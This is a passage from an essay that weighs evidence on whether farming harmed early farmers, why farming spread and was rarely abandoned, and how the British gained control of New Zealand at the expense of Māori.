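Researchers can partly resolve this by comparing the ages at which people with and without lesions died. If people with enamel grooves died younger than their neighbours without them, the grooves probably indicate lasting frailty. McFadden and colleagues report this pattern for Ancestral Puebloans, a farming people of the American Southwest. It also helps to count lesions that were still active at death separately from healed ones, because healed lesions can be a sign of recovery rather than weakness. In medieval London, people with active lesions on the bone surface tended to die earlier than others,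 while those with healed lesions tended to live longer.

These methods compare people within one population. To compare farmers with foragers, researchers would need large, well-dated samples of both from the same area, but forager cemeteries are often small. McFadden and colleagues propose computer simulations in which researchers can see every illness and death, and so work out which histories would produce a given set of skeletons.

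This objection applies less to tooth decay, which comes fairly directly from starchy food and seldom kills quickly. Larsen and colleagues describe it as more common among farmers in a wide range of places, and it is one of the best-supported harms of farming. The case for more infection is also fairly good, since diseases can pass continuously from person to person in large permanent settlements but mostly can't in small mobile bands. The evidence that farming itself made people shorter or shortened their lives is much weaker.

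### The Agta

Researchers can observe work and illness directly in living people. The Agta of the northern Philippines live mainly by fishing, gathering and hunting, but some also grow rice or work for wages. For *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time* (2019), Dyble, Thorley and colleagues recorded at regular intervals between 6am and 6pm what 359 Agta in ten communities were doing. Those who did more farming and other non-foraging work had less leisure, and the difference was greatest for women.

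Since all ten communities belong to one people, differences in climate or custom are a less likely explanation than in a comparison of distant societies. But the Agta live differently from people before farming. According to *Cooperation and partner choice among Agta hunter-gatherer children* (2023), the Agta of the Palanan area spend about a quarter of their working time on farming and wage labour, and trade much of what they forage for rice and other goods. Agta foragers may have more free time partly because they can trade for rice that their neighbours grow.

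A broader comparison gives less support to Sahlins's picture of affluence. *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* (2019) found that men worked about 45 hours a week in societies with little commercial labour and about 55 where all labour was commercial. Women worked nearly 55 hours in both. Men's hours fit his view that markets make people work more, but women's don't, and 45 hours a week is still a lot of work. The study also compares societies by how much of their labour is commercial, not by whether they farm.

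Agta women also have more children in settled camps, where people cultivate more. *Demography of grandmothering* (2025) gives a fertility rate of 7.7 children per woman in these camps and 6.6 in mobile ones. In 2016, Abigail Page and colleagues found that settled Agta had more infections and lost more of their children, but still had more surviving offspring. This would explain how early farmers could multiply despite being less healthy. The same pattern may be another reason their skeletons were short. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) suggests that early farmers in the central Mediterranean may have put energy into reproduction, or into fighting disease, at the expense of growth.

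The same figures make it hard to idealise foraging. Among the Agta as a whole, 19 percent of children died before their first birthday and more than a third before age 15.

### Who was worse off, and for how long?

Averages don't show how people shared the gains and losses. In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Timothy Kohler and colleagues estimated wealth inequality from differences in the size of more than 47,000 homes at over 1,100 sites. Lasting inequality typically appeared more than a thousand years after people began to cultivate plants. It accompanied land shortages and the rise of large settlements that dominated smaller ones, and places outside such systems often stayed fairly equal. So Diamond was right that farming societies became more unequal, but this took many generations. House size is an imperfect measure of wealth, because a family can be rich in livestock and live in a small house.

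Some of the people worst affected by farming never became farmers. *Hunter–gatherer genetics research* (2024) reports on a study of 34 forager groups in Asia. The genetic diversity of their descendants suggests that 27 of the groups shrank after farming reached their region. The decline was sharpest on islands and among groups that had been pushed into forests and highlands unsuited to large-scale farming.

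How long farmers were worse off depended on where they lived. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and concluded that farming at first impaired growth and that people took 6,000 years to recover. In South Asia, height did not recover, while in China it had fallen little. Later peasants could also be worse off than the first farmers. The medieval teeth in the enamel study had more severe grooves than those from Çatalhöyük, which were some 7,000 years older. By medieval times many peasants owed rents and taxes to people who did not farm, so their hardships reflect the demands of landlords and states as well as the effects of farming.

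Average life expectancy is far higher today than in any known forager society, largely because fewer children die. In rich countries, fewer than one in a hundred now dies before the age of five. Few people would want to give that up, and almost all of the world's eight billion people depend on domesticated plants and animals for food. But people who went hungry in 5000 BCE did not benefit from these later improvements in health.

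It is harder to decide how to count the people who exist only because farming could feed them. Suppose a valley supports 1,000 foragers whose lives are each worth 10 on some scale of wellbeing, or 10,000 farmers whose lives are each worth 6. Farming lowers the average from 10 to 6 but raises the total from 10,000 to 60,000. People who care about total wellbeing will prefer the farmers, as long as the farmers' lives are worth living, while people who care about the average will prefer the foragers. Clarke's claim concerns the average, so it could be true even if farming greatly increased the total.

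A third view is that an event is bad only if it is worse for some particular person. On this view, farming was bad for foragers who lost their land and for anyone whose own life became harder when their village took up crops. The view is harder to apply to later generations, because a change as large as farming affects who meets whom and when they have children. A peasant in the year 1300 would never have been born if his distant ancestors had gone on foraging, so farming can't have made his life worse than it would otherwise have been. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. We can still say that the peasant had a worse life than a forager would have had in the same valley, but that compares two different people.

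## Why did farming spread, and why was it so rarely given up?

The economist Bowles (2011) estimated in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* that the first farmers got no more food from an hour of work than foragers did. This makes the spread of farming harder to explain. If farming had produced more food for less work, as an older explanation holds, foragers would have had an obvious reason to take it up, and their descendants no reason to go back.

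### Less food for an hour's work

There are no records of how long the first farmers worked, so Bowles relied mostly on records of recent people. He found 15 estimates of the food gained per hour of work for cereals grown with hand tools, and five for foragers who had no vehicles or guns. He also counted the work done after the harvest. In the Mexican village of Tepoztlán in 1944, an hour of growing maize yielded 1.58 kg of grain. Losses in storage and seed for the next year left 1.35 kg, which would take another 2.35 hours to grind with stone tools. Those 3.35 hours of work gave about 3,900 kilocalories, or about 1,160 an hour. Bowles raised all the crop figures by 8 percent because the first farmers probably had more land to choose from.

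On average, crops returned 1,041 kilocalories an hour and wild foods 1,662, so farming returned 0.63 times as much as foraging. The ratio falls to 0.58 or 0.59 after allowing for the wait until harvest and the risk of relying on a few crops.

These averages are uncertain. The highest forager estimate, 2,629 kilocalories for the prehistoric Great Basin in the western United States, may be too high, and without it the ratio rises to about 0.73. Chance alone would produce a gap this large fewer than 5 times in 1,000 according to one statistical test, but about 8 times in 100 according to another. None of the 15 crop estimates is for wheat or barley, which were among the first crops in the Levant. Bowles separately calculated the returns for einkorn, a minor early wheat, using a botanist's harvest of wild plants with a flint sickle. Growing it would have returned 91 to 98 percent as much as gathering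 it, so the disadvantage may have been small where farming is oldest.

Most of the likely errors in Bowles's figures make early farming look better than it was. Recent farmers had metal blades and crops improved by thousands of years of selection, while recent foragers mostly lived on land that farmers did not want. The figures can't show exactly how much worse early farming was, but they make it unlikely that the first farmers had a large advantage.

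A little farming could still have been worthwhile. Suppose a band's best wild food gives 3,000 kilocalories an hour and its worst gives 700. A garden that gives 1,000 is better than the worst wild food, so the band gains by planting one and dropping that food. But as it farms more, it has to give up better wild foods, and eventually these give more per hour than the garden does. This explains why foragers might plant gardens, but not why so many of their descendants came to depend on crops.

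### Crowding, seasons and property

Population growth does not seem to have forced people to farm by making wild food scarce. Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, cite evidence from the ages of people in cemeteries that populations were not growing before farming began. In the Levant, the population was steady or falling for almost 800 years beforehand, and in Europe and North America the decline lasted even longer. A worse climate could also have made food scarce, but the cold period that archaeologists used to blame ended about 11,700 years ago, shortly before the first domesticated crops. People may have begun to cultivate wild cereals while it was still cold, but the start of cultivation is harder to date.

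Matranga, in *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024), argues that the important change was a larger difference between summer and winter, which shifts in the Earth's orbit caused in the northern hemisphere as the last ice age ended. In his model, a band can move between a hill and a valley or settle on the hill and store food. For example, moving might provide 1.8 units of food in summer and 0.4 in winter, while settling provides 1 unit in each. Moving provides more food in total, 2.2 units compared with 2. But Matranga assumes that an extra meal is worth more to hungry people, and measures wellbeing by adding the logarithms of the two amounts. This is equivalent to comparing their products, which are 0.72 for moving and 1 for settling, so the band does better to settle. If milder seasons gave the moving band 1.5 and 0.7 units, the product would be 1.05 and it would do better to keep moving.

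If this is right, people should have settled down and stored food before they farmed. Matranga checked four predictions in each of seven places where farming began independently, and 22 of the 28 checks supported his theory. In Mexico and Central America, some farming came before both settlement and storage. He also found that places where the difference between summer and winter temperatures was 8 °C larger adopted farming 1,000 to 1,500 years earlier. New Guinea, which is not among his seven places, is a problem for the theory. Its highlands are close to the equator, where temperatures change little over the year, yet people there were growing bananas, taro and yams more than 7,000 years ago.

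On Matranga's account, early farmers had good reason to take up farming and continue, because although they ate less on average, they no longer went hungry every year. But seasons in the northern hemisphere have since become milder and farming has not retreated, so something else must have helped to keep people farming.

Bowles and Choi emphasise property. They describe two men of the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, who planted rice about half a century ago. Other Batek harvested it and shared it with the whole group, as Batek custom required for any large amount of food, and the two men gave up farming. Few people will clear a field if anyone may take the crop. Yet one person cannot introduce private property, because respecting other people's belongings and defending your own benefits you only if most of the group does the same. This is a coordination problem, and Bowles and Choi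 think it explains why farming began independently in so few places.

They suggest that settled foragers who lived beside unusually rich sources of food, such as fishing grounds or the routes of migrating gazelle, could have come to own houses, stores and nets before anyone farmed. Once property was normal, farming could be worthwhile even if it produced no more food per hour, because crops are easier to guard than wild food and so cause fewer disputes. Foragers share a territory that averages about 60 square kilometres per family of five, which a family could never fence off. In early Neolithic Europe, a single hectare of wheat could supply more than two thirds of the calories such a family needed.

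NPR's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013) reports that in an earlier computer simulation by Bowles and Choi, farming arose only in groups that recognised private property, and property and farming then reinforced each other. By 2019, Bowles and Choi thought property had probably come first. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did humans go from foraging to farming?* reports similar results from another model, in which property rights, small groups and a conservative attitude to change all favoured farming.

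The property theory is hard to test. Foragers in California owned boats, stores and bead money for a long time without taking up farming, but Bowles and Choi's model allows for that too. A long-lasting early farming village with no private stores or plots would be better evidence against the theory. People in Australia kept foraging on good farmland until Europeans arrived, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because Bowles and Choi attribute it to a lack of private property and Matranga to the southern hemisphere's milder seasons. *Unravelling domestication*, the introduction to a collection of research papers, concludes that no single cause can explain how farming began in places as different as tropical forests, deserts and high mountains.

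### Crops that rulers could tax

Bowles and Choi's dates show that rulers who lived off farmers appeared too late to have started farming, but these rulers had an interest in keeping farmers at work.

| Region | First domesticated crops (years ago) | First state (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest Asia | 11,500 | 5,500 |
| Northern Peru | 10,000 | 2,200 |
| Mexico | 9,000 | 2,400 |
| Highland New Guinea | more than 7,000 | none before European colonisation |

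Lasting inequality also arose long after farming began. In *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality*, Bowles and Fochesato (2024) suspect that early farmers actively prevented anyone from becoming much richer than the rest.

Rulers may still help to explain why later farmers kept farming. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022), in *The Origin of the State*, compared societies over several thousand years and found that growing cereals led to hierarchy, but found no such effect from more productive land. Farmers have to harvest cereals and store them in accessible places, where others can take them (University of Warwick, *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation*). A replication report, also titled *The Origin of the State*, lists the study's further claim that societies living on roots or tubers are about as hierarchical as societies that do not farm.

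The political scientist James C. Scott makes a similar argument in *Against the Grain* (2017). Grain ripens above ground and all at about the same time, so a tax collector knows when to come and how much to expect. A farmer who grows cassava can leave it in the ground and dig it up when the collector has gone. Scott argues that early states needed workers badly enough to hold them by force, and that many of their subjects ran away when they could.

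Taxation would have made farming harder to leave in Mesopotamia or Egypt, but it isn't necessary for a lock-in to farming, since people in New Guinea farmed for thousands of years without a state.

### Replacing foragers or converting them

Farming could also spread even if it did not appeal to foragers. Farmers' numbers grew because settled people could have more children, as settled Agta do. Bowles adds that farmers had stores and livestock worth stealing, so they may have invested more in weapons and used them, along with their greater numbers, to take their neighbours' land.

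Ancient DNA can show whether farming spread because farmers moved or because foragers took it up. In 2019 Michal Feldman and colleagues found that the early farmers of central Anatolia, in modern Turkey, descended mostly from earlier local foragers. Early farmers in the Levant and in what is now Iran had different ancestries, so neighbouring peoples in this region took up farming without one of them replacing the rest.

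In most of Europe, by contrast, farmers whose ancestors came from Anatolia carried their crops and animals west. At first they mixed only a little with local foragers, but the share of forager ancestry rose in many places over the next two thousand years, so some foragers or their children joined farming communities. In Britain, where farming arrived about 4000 BCE, Selina Brace and colleagues (2019) found that the foragers left little genetic trace.

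The farmers may have killed the foragers or driven them out, but peaceful mixing could have left almost as little forager ancestry. If 10 foragers and 200 farmers merged into one community and all had equally large families, less than 5 percent of their descendants' ancestry would come from the foragers. We can't work out from DNA alone how much violence, disease and the farmers' greater numbers each contributed to the replacement. In any of these cases, though, farming could spread across Europe without most of Europe's foragers choosing it.

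### The population ratchet

The same population growth made farming hard to give up. An imaginary valley can feed either 10 foragers or 200 farmers. Ten people take up farming there, and their numbers then grow by 0.1 percent a year.

| Years since they began to farm | People in the valley | Share whom foraging could feed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 700 | 20 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 50 | 20% |
| 2,300 | 100 | 10% |
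| 3,000 | 200 | 5% |

In the first generation, everyone could return to foraging. After 700 years, half the population would have to leave or die before the rest could return, and after 3,000 years, 19 out of 20 would. The population would grow by only about one person in the first century, so nobody would notice that returning was becoming harder.

Even the 5 percent could return to foraging only if the other 190 people left. Each forager needs a tenth of the valley, which by then feeds 20 farmers, so a family of five living by foraging alone would need the land that feeds 100 people. The villagers could gradually reduce their numbers by having fewer children, but that would leave them vulnerable to larger neighbours.

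Farming also changed the land and what people knew. Fields and grazing animals replaced wild plants and game, so a valley that once fed 10 foragers might now feed only five. A farmer's child would also have had a lot to learn before living as a forager. In the mid-twentieth century, Aboriginal people on Groote Eylandt, off northern Australia, ate more than 300 kinds of animals and plants. Clarke suggested that lost skills helped to keep people farming, but they were probably a weaker obstacle to giving it up than population size. A population can't shrink within a few generations without a disaster, but people can learn to live from new wild foods in that time, and most early farmers continued to hunt and gather.

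People may be able to leave farming again if an epidemic or famine reduces the population, if they find empty land, or if hunting becomes more productive.

### People who gave up farming

Some of the earliest attempts at farming seem to have been given up. At Ohalo II, in modern Israel, settled foragers grew wild cereals 23,000 years ago, then apparently stopped. Bowles and Choi report that archaeologists have found nothing comparable in the area from the next 8,000 years. The Natufians, foragers who lived in the Levant before farming, may also have grown cereals for a while between 15,000 and 13,000 years ago. Populations then were small enough to live on wild food.

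In 2012 the archaeologists Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller used radiocarbon dates for cereal grains and wild foods such as hazelnuts to argue that people in much of Britain had given up growing cereals. The dates suggest that cereals became rare about 3300 BCE, some 700 years after farming arrived, and were not common again until about 1500 BCE. The population seems to have fallen in the same period, as the ratchet would lead us to expect. But people still kept cattle and pigs, so they turned from crops to herding and wild plants rather than back to foraging alone. In 2015, however, Rosie Bishop argued that people in Scotland had grown cereals throughout.

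Other groups that appear to have returned to foraging may never have farmed. Around 3000 BCE, people of the Pitted Ware culture lived by hunting seals and fishing on the Baltic coasts of Sweden, where others had already farmed. Some archaeologists took them for farmers who had gone back to hunting and fishing, but their DNA shows that they descended mainly from foragers.

The Cheyenne of North America gave up farming. They had grown maize in villages in what are now Minnesota and the Dakotas, but in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries they moved onto the Great Plains to hunt bison on horseback. Horses, which the Spanish had brought to the Americas, let hunters follow the herds and kill far more than they could on foot. The Cheyenne still relied partly on other villages' farming, trading with them for maize. Their new way of life lasted only until the later nineteenth century, when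 commercial hunters destroyed the herds and the United States forced the peoples of the Plains onto reservations.

The settlers of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, were descended from Polynesian farmers, but the climate was too cold for their crops, so they lived by fishing, sealing and gathering. They could all live this way because the islands had been uninhabited before they arrived.

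David Graeber, an anthropologist, and David Wengrow, an archaeologist, think it is wrong to treat cases like these as exceptions. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), they argue that communities moved in and out of farming for thousands of years and often combined it with foraging by choice. Part of their evidence is that crops changed slowly. Bowles cites an estimate that people could fully domesticate a wild cereal in fewer than ten generations, but domesticating rice in China took as long as 5,000 years. Graeber and Wengrow infer that people in the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land from the Levant to the Persian Gulf, grew cereals for a long time without committing to farming.

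The slow pace is consistent with their view but doesn't prove it. Crops would also change slowly if farmers often replaced their seed with seed from wild stands, or harvested in ways that didn't favour the plants best suited to fields. *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* (2018) describes the change as a series of small steps that each gave people a little more control over their food. People could usually reverse a step, but that became harder as their numbers grew.

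More recent societies give some support to both sides. Bowles and Choi cite figures for 870 small-scale societies, most from around the middle of the twentieth century. Of these, 46 percent got either at most 15 percent or at least 85 percent of their food from farming and herding, while only 21 percent got between 35 and 65 percent from those sources. Bowles and Choi take this as a sign that societies tend towards one extreme or the other. But one society in five is a lot for an arrangement that is supposed to be unstable, and they acknowledge that some mixed economies lasted for many centuries.

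Graeber and Wengrow are right that taking up farming did not trap people immediately, and for thousands of years many communities could probably have stopped. But none of these cases shows a densely settled farming population returning to foraging without shrinking. The people who left farming had small or already shrinking populations, moved to sparsely populated land, or still got some of their food from farms. These local exits don't refute lock-in for the species as a whole, because there is no empty land for everyone to move to. Perhaps 5 million people were alive at the end of the last ice age, when everyone lived by foraging. Even if the Earth could now support ten times as many foragers, they would be less than 1 percent of today's population.

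## How did Māori lose control of New Zealand?

Nobody planned the spread of farming, but many of the people involved in the colonisation of New Zealand wrote down what they wanted. The British gained control of the country at the expense of Māori in about a century. Clarke describes an exchange of land for guns, early gains from trade, and unclear British intentions followed by force. Much of this outline is accurate, but the gun trade and the large land sales mostly happened in different decades. He also leaves out disease, the settlers' Parliament and courts, and the organised attempts by Māori to stop selling land.

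| Year | Māori | Settlers | Share of North Island land in Māori ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1769 | about 100,000 | 0 | all |
| 1840 | 80,000 | 2,000 | most |
| 1858–60 | 56,000 | 59,000 | 80% |
| 1874 | 47,000 | 299,000 | – |
| 1890–91 | 44,000 | 624,000 | 40% |
| 1901–10 | 46,000 | 770,000 | 27% |

The population figures from 1840 onwards come from Te Ara, New Zealand's official online encyclopedia. The land shares are calculated from district figures in *National Overview*, which the historian Ward (1997) compiled for the Waitangi Tribunal, the body that investigates Māori claims against the government. By 1939 the Māori share of North Island land had fallen to about 10 percent.

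Māori had sold almost all of the South Island by 1860, which left them with only about 35 percent of the country. But most Māori lived in the North Island, where they still owned four-fifths of the land.

### Muskets and disease

James Cook's crew shot several Māori dead within days of landing in 1769, but according to Clarke most early contact was peaceful. Whalers and sealers stopped for food and timber, and missionaries settled from 1814. Māori soon took up pigs and potatoes, and the demographers Pool and Kukutai, in *Taupori Māori*, think that the better diet made Māori less vulnerable to infection. Trade benefited many tribes for decades, and in 1860 Māori still had a dominant role in the country's agriculture, according to Te Ara's *Māori land ownership in 1860*. A chief who welcomed settlers in 1840 had good reason to expect more trade.

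In 1820 Hongi Hika, a leader of the northern Ngāpuhi tribe, visited England, and he acquired several hundred muskets in Sydney on his way home. His raids on tribes with few guns were among the worst of the Musket Wars, a series of conflicts between about 1810 and 1840. A tribe was safer with muskets whatever its neighbours did, so every tribe had to buy them. Clarke rightly calls this a collective action problem, like that of shopkeepers who all open on Sundays.

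He is less accurate about how tribes paid for their muskets, which was mostly with flax, potatoes and pigs. Boast's *Te tango whenua* describes the land deals before 1840 as mostly for missions, wharves, timber cutting and the families of settlers who had married Māori women, along with a rush of speculation from Sydney. The New Zealand Company, a private colonising business, did include muskets in its payment for the land around Wellington in 1839, but by then most tribes were armed and the wars were nearly over. The largest land sales came later and were for cash.

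Pool and Kukutai estimate that about 4,000 Māori died each year between 1810 and 1840, perhaps 700 of them directly or indirectly because of war. They conclude that new diseases such as influenza and measles did more to reduce the population. NZHistory's *Māori and European population numbers, 1838–1901* calls the wars a major factor too. These views differ less than they seem to, since 700 deaths a year for 30 years comes to 21,000, about a fifth of the 1769 population.

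Disease fits none of Clarke's five mechanisms. Nobody chose it, and no agreement between tribes could have kept it out once ships were calling regularly. It weakened Māori, but immigration did more to make them a minority. Even if Māori had still numbered 100,000 in 1874, settlers would have outnumbered them three to one.

### A treaty in two languages

In the 1830s, different British groups wanted different things from New Zealand. Missionaries wanted converts, the New Zealand Company wanted land to sell, and speculators wanted titles that a future government would recognise. Ministers in London mainly wanted to control all of them. According to Ward, ministers recognised that colonisation had already begun but wrongly believed that settlers had overwhelmed Māori and bought much of their land. They therefore expected to rescue Māori from the settlers rather than coerce Māori themselves.

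In 1840 William Hobson, a naval captain, arrived to negotiate a treaty. The first chiefs signed it at Waitangi on 6 February. Its two versions differ on who would hold authority.

| | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| What the chiefs gave the Queen | "all the rights and powers of sovereignty" | *kāwanatanga*, the right to govern |
| What they kept | Possession of their lands, forests, fisheries and other property | *tino rangatiratanga*, the full authority of chiefs, over their lands, villages and treasures |

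Māori had no exact word for sovereignty, because no chief ruled the whole country. NZHistory explains that the translators used *kāwanatanga*, which Māori knew from the Bible and from the title of the governor of New South Wales. A chief could reasonably think he was accepting a governor over the settlers while continuing to run his own affairs. The Waitangi Tribunal's *Signing of te Tiriti* notes that the preambles also differ: in the English one the Queen intends to provide for British settlement, while in the Māori one her main promises are to secure the tribes' authority and their land.

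Clarke writes that around 540 chiefs signed the Māori text. 1News' *Te Tiriti* (2024) gives more than 500 for the Māori text and about 40 for the English, so his figure is roughly the total for both. The correction strengthens his point that intentions were unclear, since almost everyone signed the Māori text, which promised chiefs more. But according to Te Ara's *Māori- and English-language versions*, what people said at the meetings may have mattered more than either text. William Colenso, a missionary who was at Waitangi, feared that the chiefs did not understand what they were signing.

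Historians and lawyers still disagree about what each side meant. In 2014 the Waitangi Tribunal found that the northern chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty. The legal historian Ned Fletcher argued in *The English Text of the Treaty of Waitangi* (2022) that the drafters of the English text also expected the tribes to keep governing themselves, and that the two versions therefore largely agree. If he is right, the conflict arose more because later officials ignored the original plan than because the translation was bad.

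Chiefs who refused to sign the Treaty of Waitangi could not keep their people out of the arrangement. In May 1840, while his agents were still collecting signatures, Hobson proclaimed British sovereignty over the whole country. Te Wherowhero, the leading chief of the Waikato region, never signed, and in 1858 he became the first Māori king.

According to Ward, officials realised within months that Māori were stronger and less compliant than London had thought, and that the government, which had planned to pay for the colony by selling land to settlers, had little land of its own. The government had also agreed to give the New Zealand Company a charter, and officials did not believe they could stop people from coming. So they began to press Māori for land. This is path dependence, because earlier decisions based on false information limited what officials thought they could do next.

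### Buying two thirds of the country

The Treaty made the government the only legal buyer of Māori land, and this rule applied for most of the period from 1840 to 1865. Boast reports that some historians emphasise the profit, as the government could buy cheaply, sell at a higher price and spend the difference on bringing in more settlers. He thinks it more likely that Britain introduced the rule because it did so in all its colonies, partly to protect the inhabitants from private buyers. Ward adds that Māori could not lease out land they held by custom, so a tribe that wanted to raise money from its land had to sell it. The government acquired about two thirds of New Zealand in this way.

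In the 1840s the colonial government was not yet strong enough to take land by force in most places. In 1843 Ngāti Toa fought off armed settlers who had come to support a disputed survey at Wairau, in the South Island, and more than 20 settlers died. When the northern chief Hone Heke rose against the government in 1845, other northern chiefs helped to defeat him, and Auckland depended on the support or neutrality of the tribes around it. Ward considers Heke's response unreasonable, because the governor had made real concessions to him. He is less sure about the fighting near Wellington in 1846. Some historians think Governor George Grey sent in troops just when Māori were trying to cooperate. Grey also seized Te Rauparaha, the best-known chief of Ngāti Toa, and then bought Porirua and Wairau from those who remained.

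The largest purchase followed in 1848, when Henry Kemp bought much of the South Island from the Ngāi Tahu tribe for £2,000. Clarke describes this as over 30 percent of New Zealand for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. The percentage assumes the usual figure of 20 million acres, which Te Ara's *The Ngāi Tahu claim* also uses. However, the boundaries were vague, and Ngāi Tahu's *Kemp's Deed, 1848* (2017) gives 13,551,400 acres, or about 20 percent. Clarke's conversion may also be a little low, since Ngāi Tahu's *Whāia te ara o te Kareao* values £200 paid in 1849 at $30,382 today, which would make £2,000 worth about $304,000. With either set of figures, the government paid one or two cents an acre in today's money.

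Ngāi Tahu did not think this was a fair price. England's *Land sold for under 0.1 p.c. of asking price* reports evidence to the Waitangi Tribunal in 1987 that the tribe first asked for £5 million, and agreed to £2,000 only because Kemp promised that it could keep the land it wanted and its rights to natural food. The government then set aside 6,359 acres, about ten per person. The deed's Māori text also reserved *mahinga kai*, places where people get food. Officials took this to mean gardens, while Ngāi Tahu understood it to include places for fishing and gathering.

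A tribe that refused to sell could lose its land and get nothing for it. According to the Christchurch Art Gallery, officials threatened to buy Ngāi Tahu land from other tribes that did not own it. In 1849 a chief asked £2 million for the harbour that would serve the new town of Christchurch. Commissioner Walter Mantell told him that his people would lose all claim to reserves unless they signed, and they accepted £200. The Waitangi Tribunal later called this a forced sale. In the South Island, manipulation was part of the purchases through which the British established themselves, although Clarke places it after they had done so.

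### The Māori king and the settlers' Parliament

From about 1853, tribes in much of the North Island held large meetings to stop further land sales, and they placed land under *tapu*, a sacred restriction, so that no faction could sell it. In 1858 several tribes chose Te Wherowhero as king to hold their land together and keep order in their districts. The Kīngitanga, or King movement, was an attempt to solve the collective action problem that Clarke describes. Any one chief could gain by selling, but each sale brought in more settlers and weakened the rest.

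Not every tribe joined, because some distrusted old rivals and others valued, with some reason, their alliance with the government. Ward notes that the British presence had helped people from Taranaki and Wairarapa return in the 1840s to lands they had abandoned during the Musket Wars. At a meeting of northern chiefs in 1879, one speaker credited the Treaty with ending the wars between tribes, although the chiefs went on to list many grievances.

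On the British side, power was also shifting to the settlers. An act of 1852 gave the colony its own Parliament, but a man could vote only if he owned or rented enough property. Most Māori held their land in common, which in practice did not qualify them to vote. Settlers with land could therefore vote for laws that got them more of it. By 1865, Ward writes, the settlers' ministers controlled policy towards Māori, and "the Crown" in New Zealand was essentially the settlers. Clarke does not list regulatory capture for this case, but the case is a strong example of it, because the people who stood to gain from buying land had taken over the government that had promised to protect Māori landowners.

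In 1860 the governor accepted an offer of land at Waitara, in Taranaki, from a minor chief whose senior, Wiremu Kīngi, opposed the sale. War began when troops moved in to enforce the purchase. In July 1863 Grey, now governor for a second time, invaded the Waikato, the centre of the King movement. At the height of the fighting, more than 10,000 British and colonial troops faced a few thousand Māori who also had to plant and harvest their own food. Britain supplied most of the troops, and the settlers could hardly have won such a war in 1863 without them.

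Parliament passed the New Zealand Settlements Act that December, which let the government confiscate land in districts where it judged people to be in rebellion. Parliament also authorised a loan of £3 million for the war and for new settlements, and ministers expected to repay much of it by selling the confiscated land. The government therefore had a financial reason to take more land than it needed for security. It confiscated roughly three million acres, including land that belonged to tribes who had fought on its side. Some of this land later went back to Māori, though not always to the right owners. Māori owned 91 percent of the Waikato district in 1860 and 17 percent in 1890.

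Some settlers objected to the confiscations at the time. William Martin, the former chief justice, warned in 1863 that confiscation in Ireland had produced only a "brooding sense of wrong". Donald McLean, who had earlier bought much of the land for the government, decided in 1869 that the confiscations were an expensive mistake.

### How a court turned land into shares

Clarke's account of how the British opposed Māori attempts to regain influence is mostly about war and confiscation, but far more land changed hands under the Native Lands Acts of 1862 and 1865, which ended the government's monopoly on buying Māori land. According to Ward, Māori lost about eight million acres under these and later acts between 1865 and 1890.

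The acts set up the Native Land Court. When a group of Māori brought a block of land before it, a judge decided who owned the block under Māori custom, and the owners received a certificate. They could exchange this for a title like a settler's, and then lease, farm or sell the land. By June 1872 the court had issued titles to just over five million acres. Nobody had to apply, but a single claimant could start a case, and anyone who stayed away risked losing their rights.

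Under custom, a person had rights to use land as a member of a family and a wider kin group, and could not sell it to outsiders on their own. The 1865 act allowed at most ten names on a certificate. The people named were perhaps meant to be trustees for the others, but the law treated them as full owners. In Hawke's Bay, storekeepers gave chiefs generous credit for fencing wire, building materials, brandy and suits, and many chiefs paid with their interests in land. An 1873 act required the court to record every owner, but a buyer could then approach the owners one at a time and later ask the court to divide the block.

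Suppose 50 people own a block and each share is worth £10 as long as nobody sells. A buyer offers £8 for each share. If half of the owners accept, the court divides the block, and the rest may be left with poorer land and a bill for the survey, so that their shares fall to £5. An owner will therefore sell unless she trusts the others not to, and one who owes a storekeeper £8 may have to sell regardless. In practice, the survey alone could cost 20 to 25 percent of a block's value. Boast cites the chief Wī Pere, who described people travelling so far to a hearing that their food and other expenses used up the value of their land.

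The tribes had already solved this problem by leaving such decisions to the group. Parliament replaced that solution with a system in which buyers could pay individual owners for their signatures. Ward finds that, from the 1840s onwards, sales slowed or stopped whenever Māori controlled them collectively, and settlers and the government then found a way around that control. He accepts that individual owners had their own reasons to sell, including debt, ambition and plans to improve the land they kept. Boast gives some evidence against a simple plot. The court sometimes defied ministers, and an 1873 inquiry rejected claims that settlers in Hawke's Bay had committed fraud, though it strongly criticised how the court worked.

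The land losses harmed Māori health for decades. Pool and Kukutai report that child deaths rose markedly in each region after Māori there had lost their land. Forty percent of Māori girls born in the 1890s died before their first birthday.

### When could it still have gone otherwise?

Clarke ends his account in 1872, about when the fighting stopped. But several outcomes might have been avoidable, and each became harder to avoid at a different time.

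By 1840, Britain probably could not have kept settlers out. Ward doubts that any government could have stopped unofficial migration, and points to the gold rushes, which brought in tens of thousands of people from 1861. After that, Māori were very unlikely to remain a majority. But even as a minority, they could have continued to own and govern much of the North Island.

Ward thinks politicians could have recognised the King movement in some form in the early 1860s, as London suggested. The act of 1852 already allowed for districts where Māori would live under their own laws, but no government used that power. Ward argues that ministers and Grey did not seriously pursue recognition because it would have closed the Waikato to settlers. A decade later, Britain took over Fiji, rejected most settlers' land claims there and returned the bulk of the land to Fijians, largely because of what had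 happened in New Zealand. Fiji shows that the same empire could choose another policy, though the comparison is imperfect because Fiji had few settlers and they had no parliament of their own.

Historians also disagree about what caused the wars and how much they settled. Keith Sinclair, in *The Origins of the Maori Wars* (1957), treated the settlers' demand for land as the main cause. James Belich, in *The New Zealand Wars* (1986), gave more weight to Britain's wish to turn its nominal sovereignty into actual control, and argued that its victories were much less complete than people at the time believed. After the invasion, the king and his followers withdrew to the King Country, a district south of the Waikato, and kept the government out until the early 1880s. Māori still owned 81 percent of the district in 1890. This suggests that the events of 1863 were a turning point but did not end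 Māori independence.

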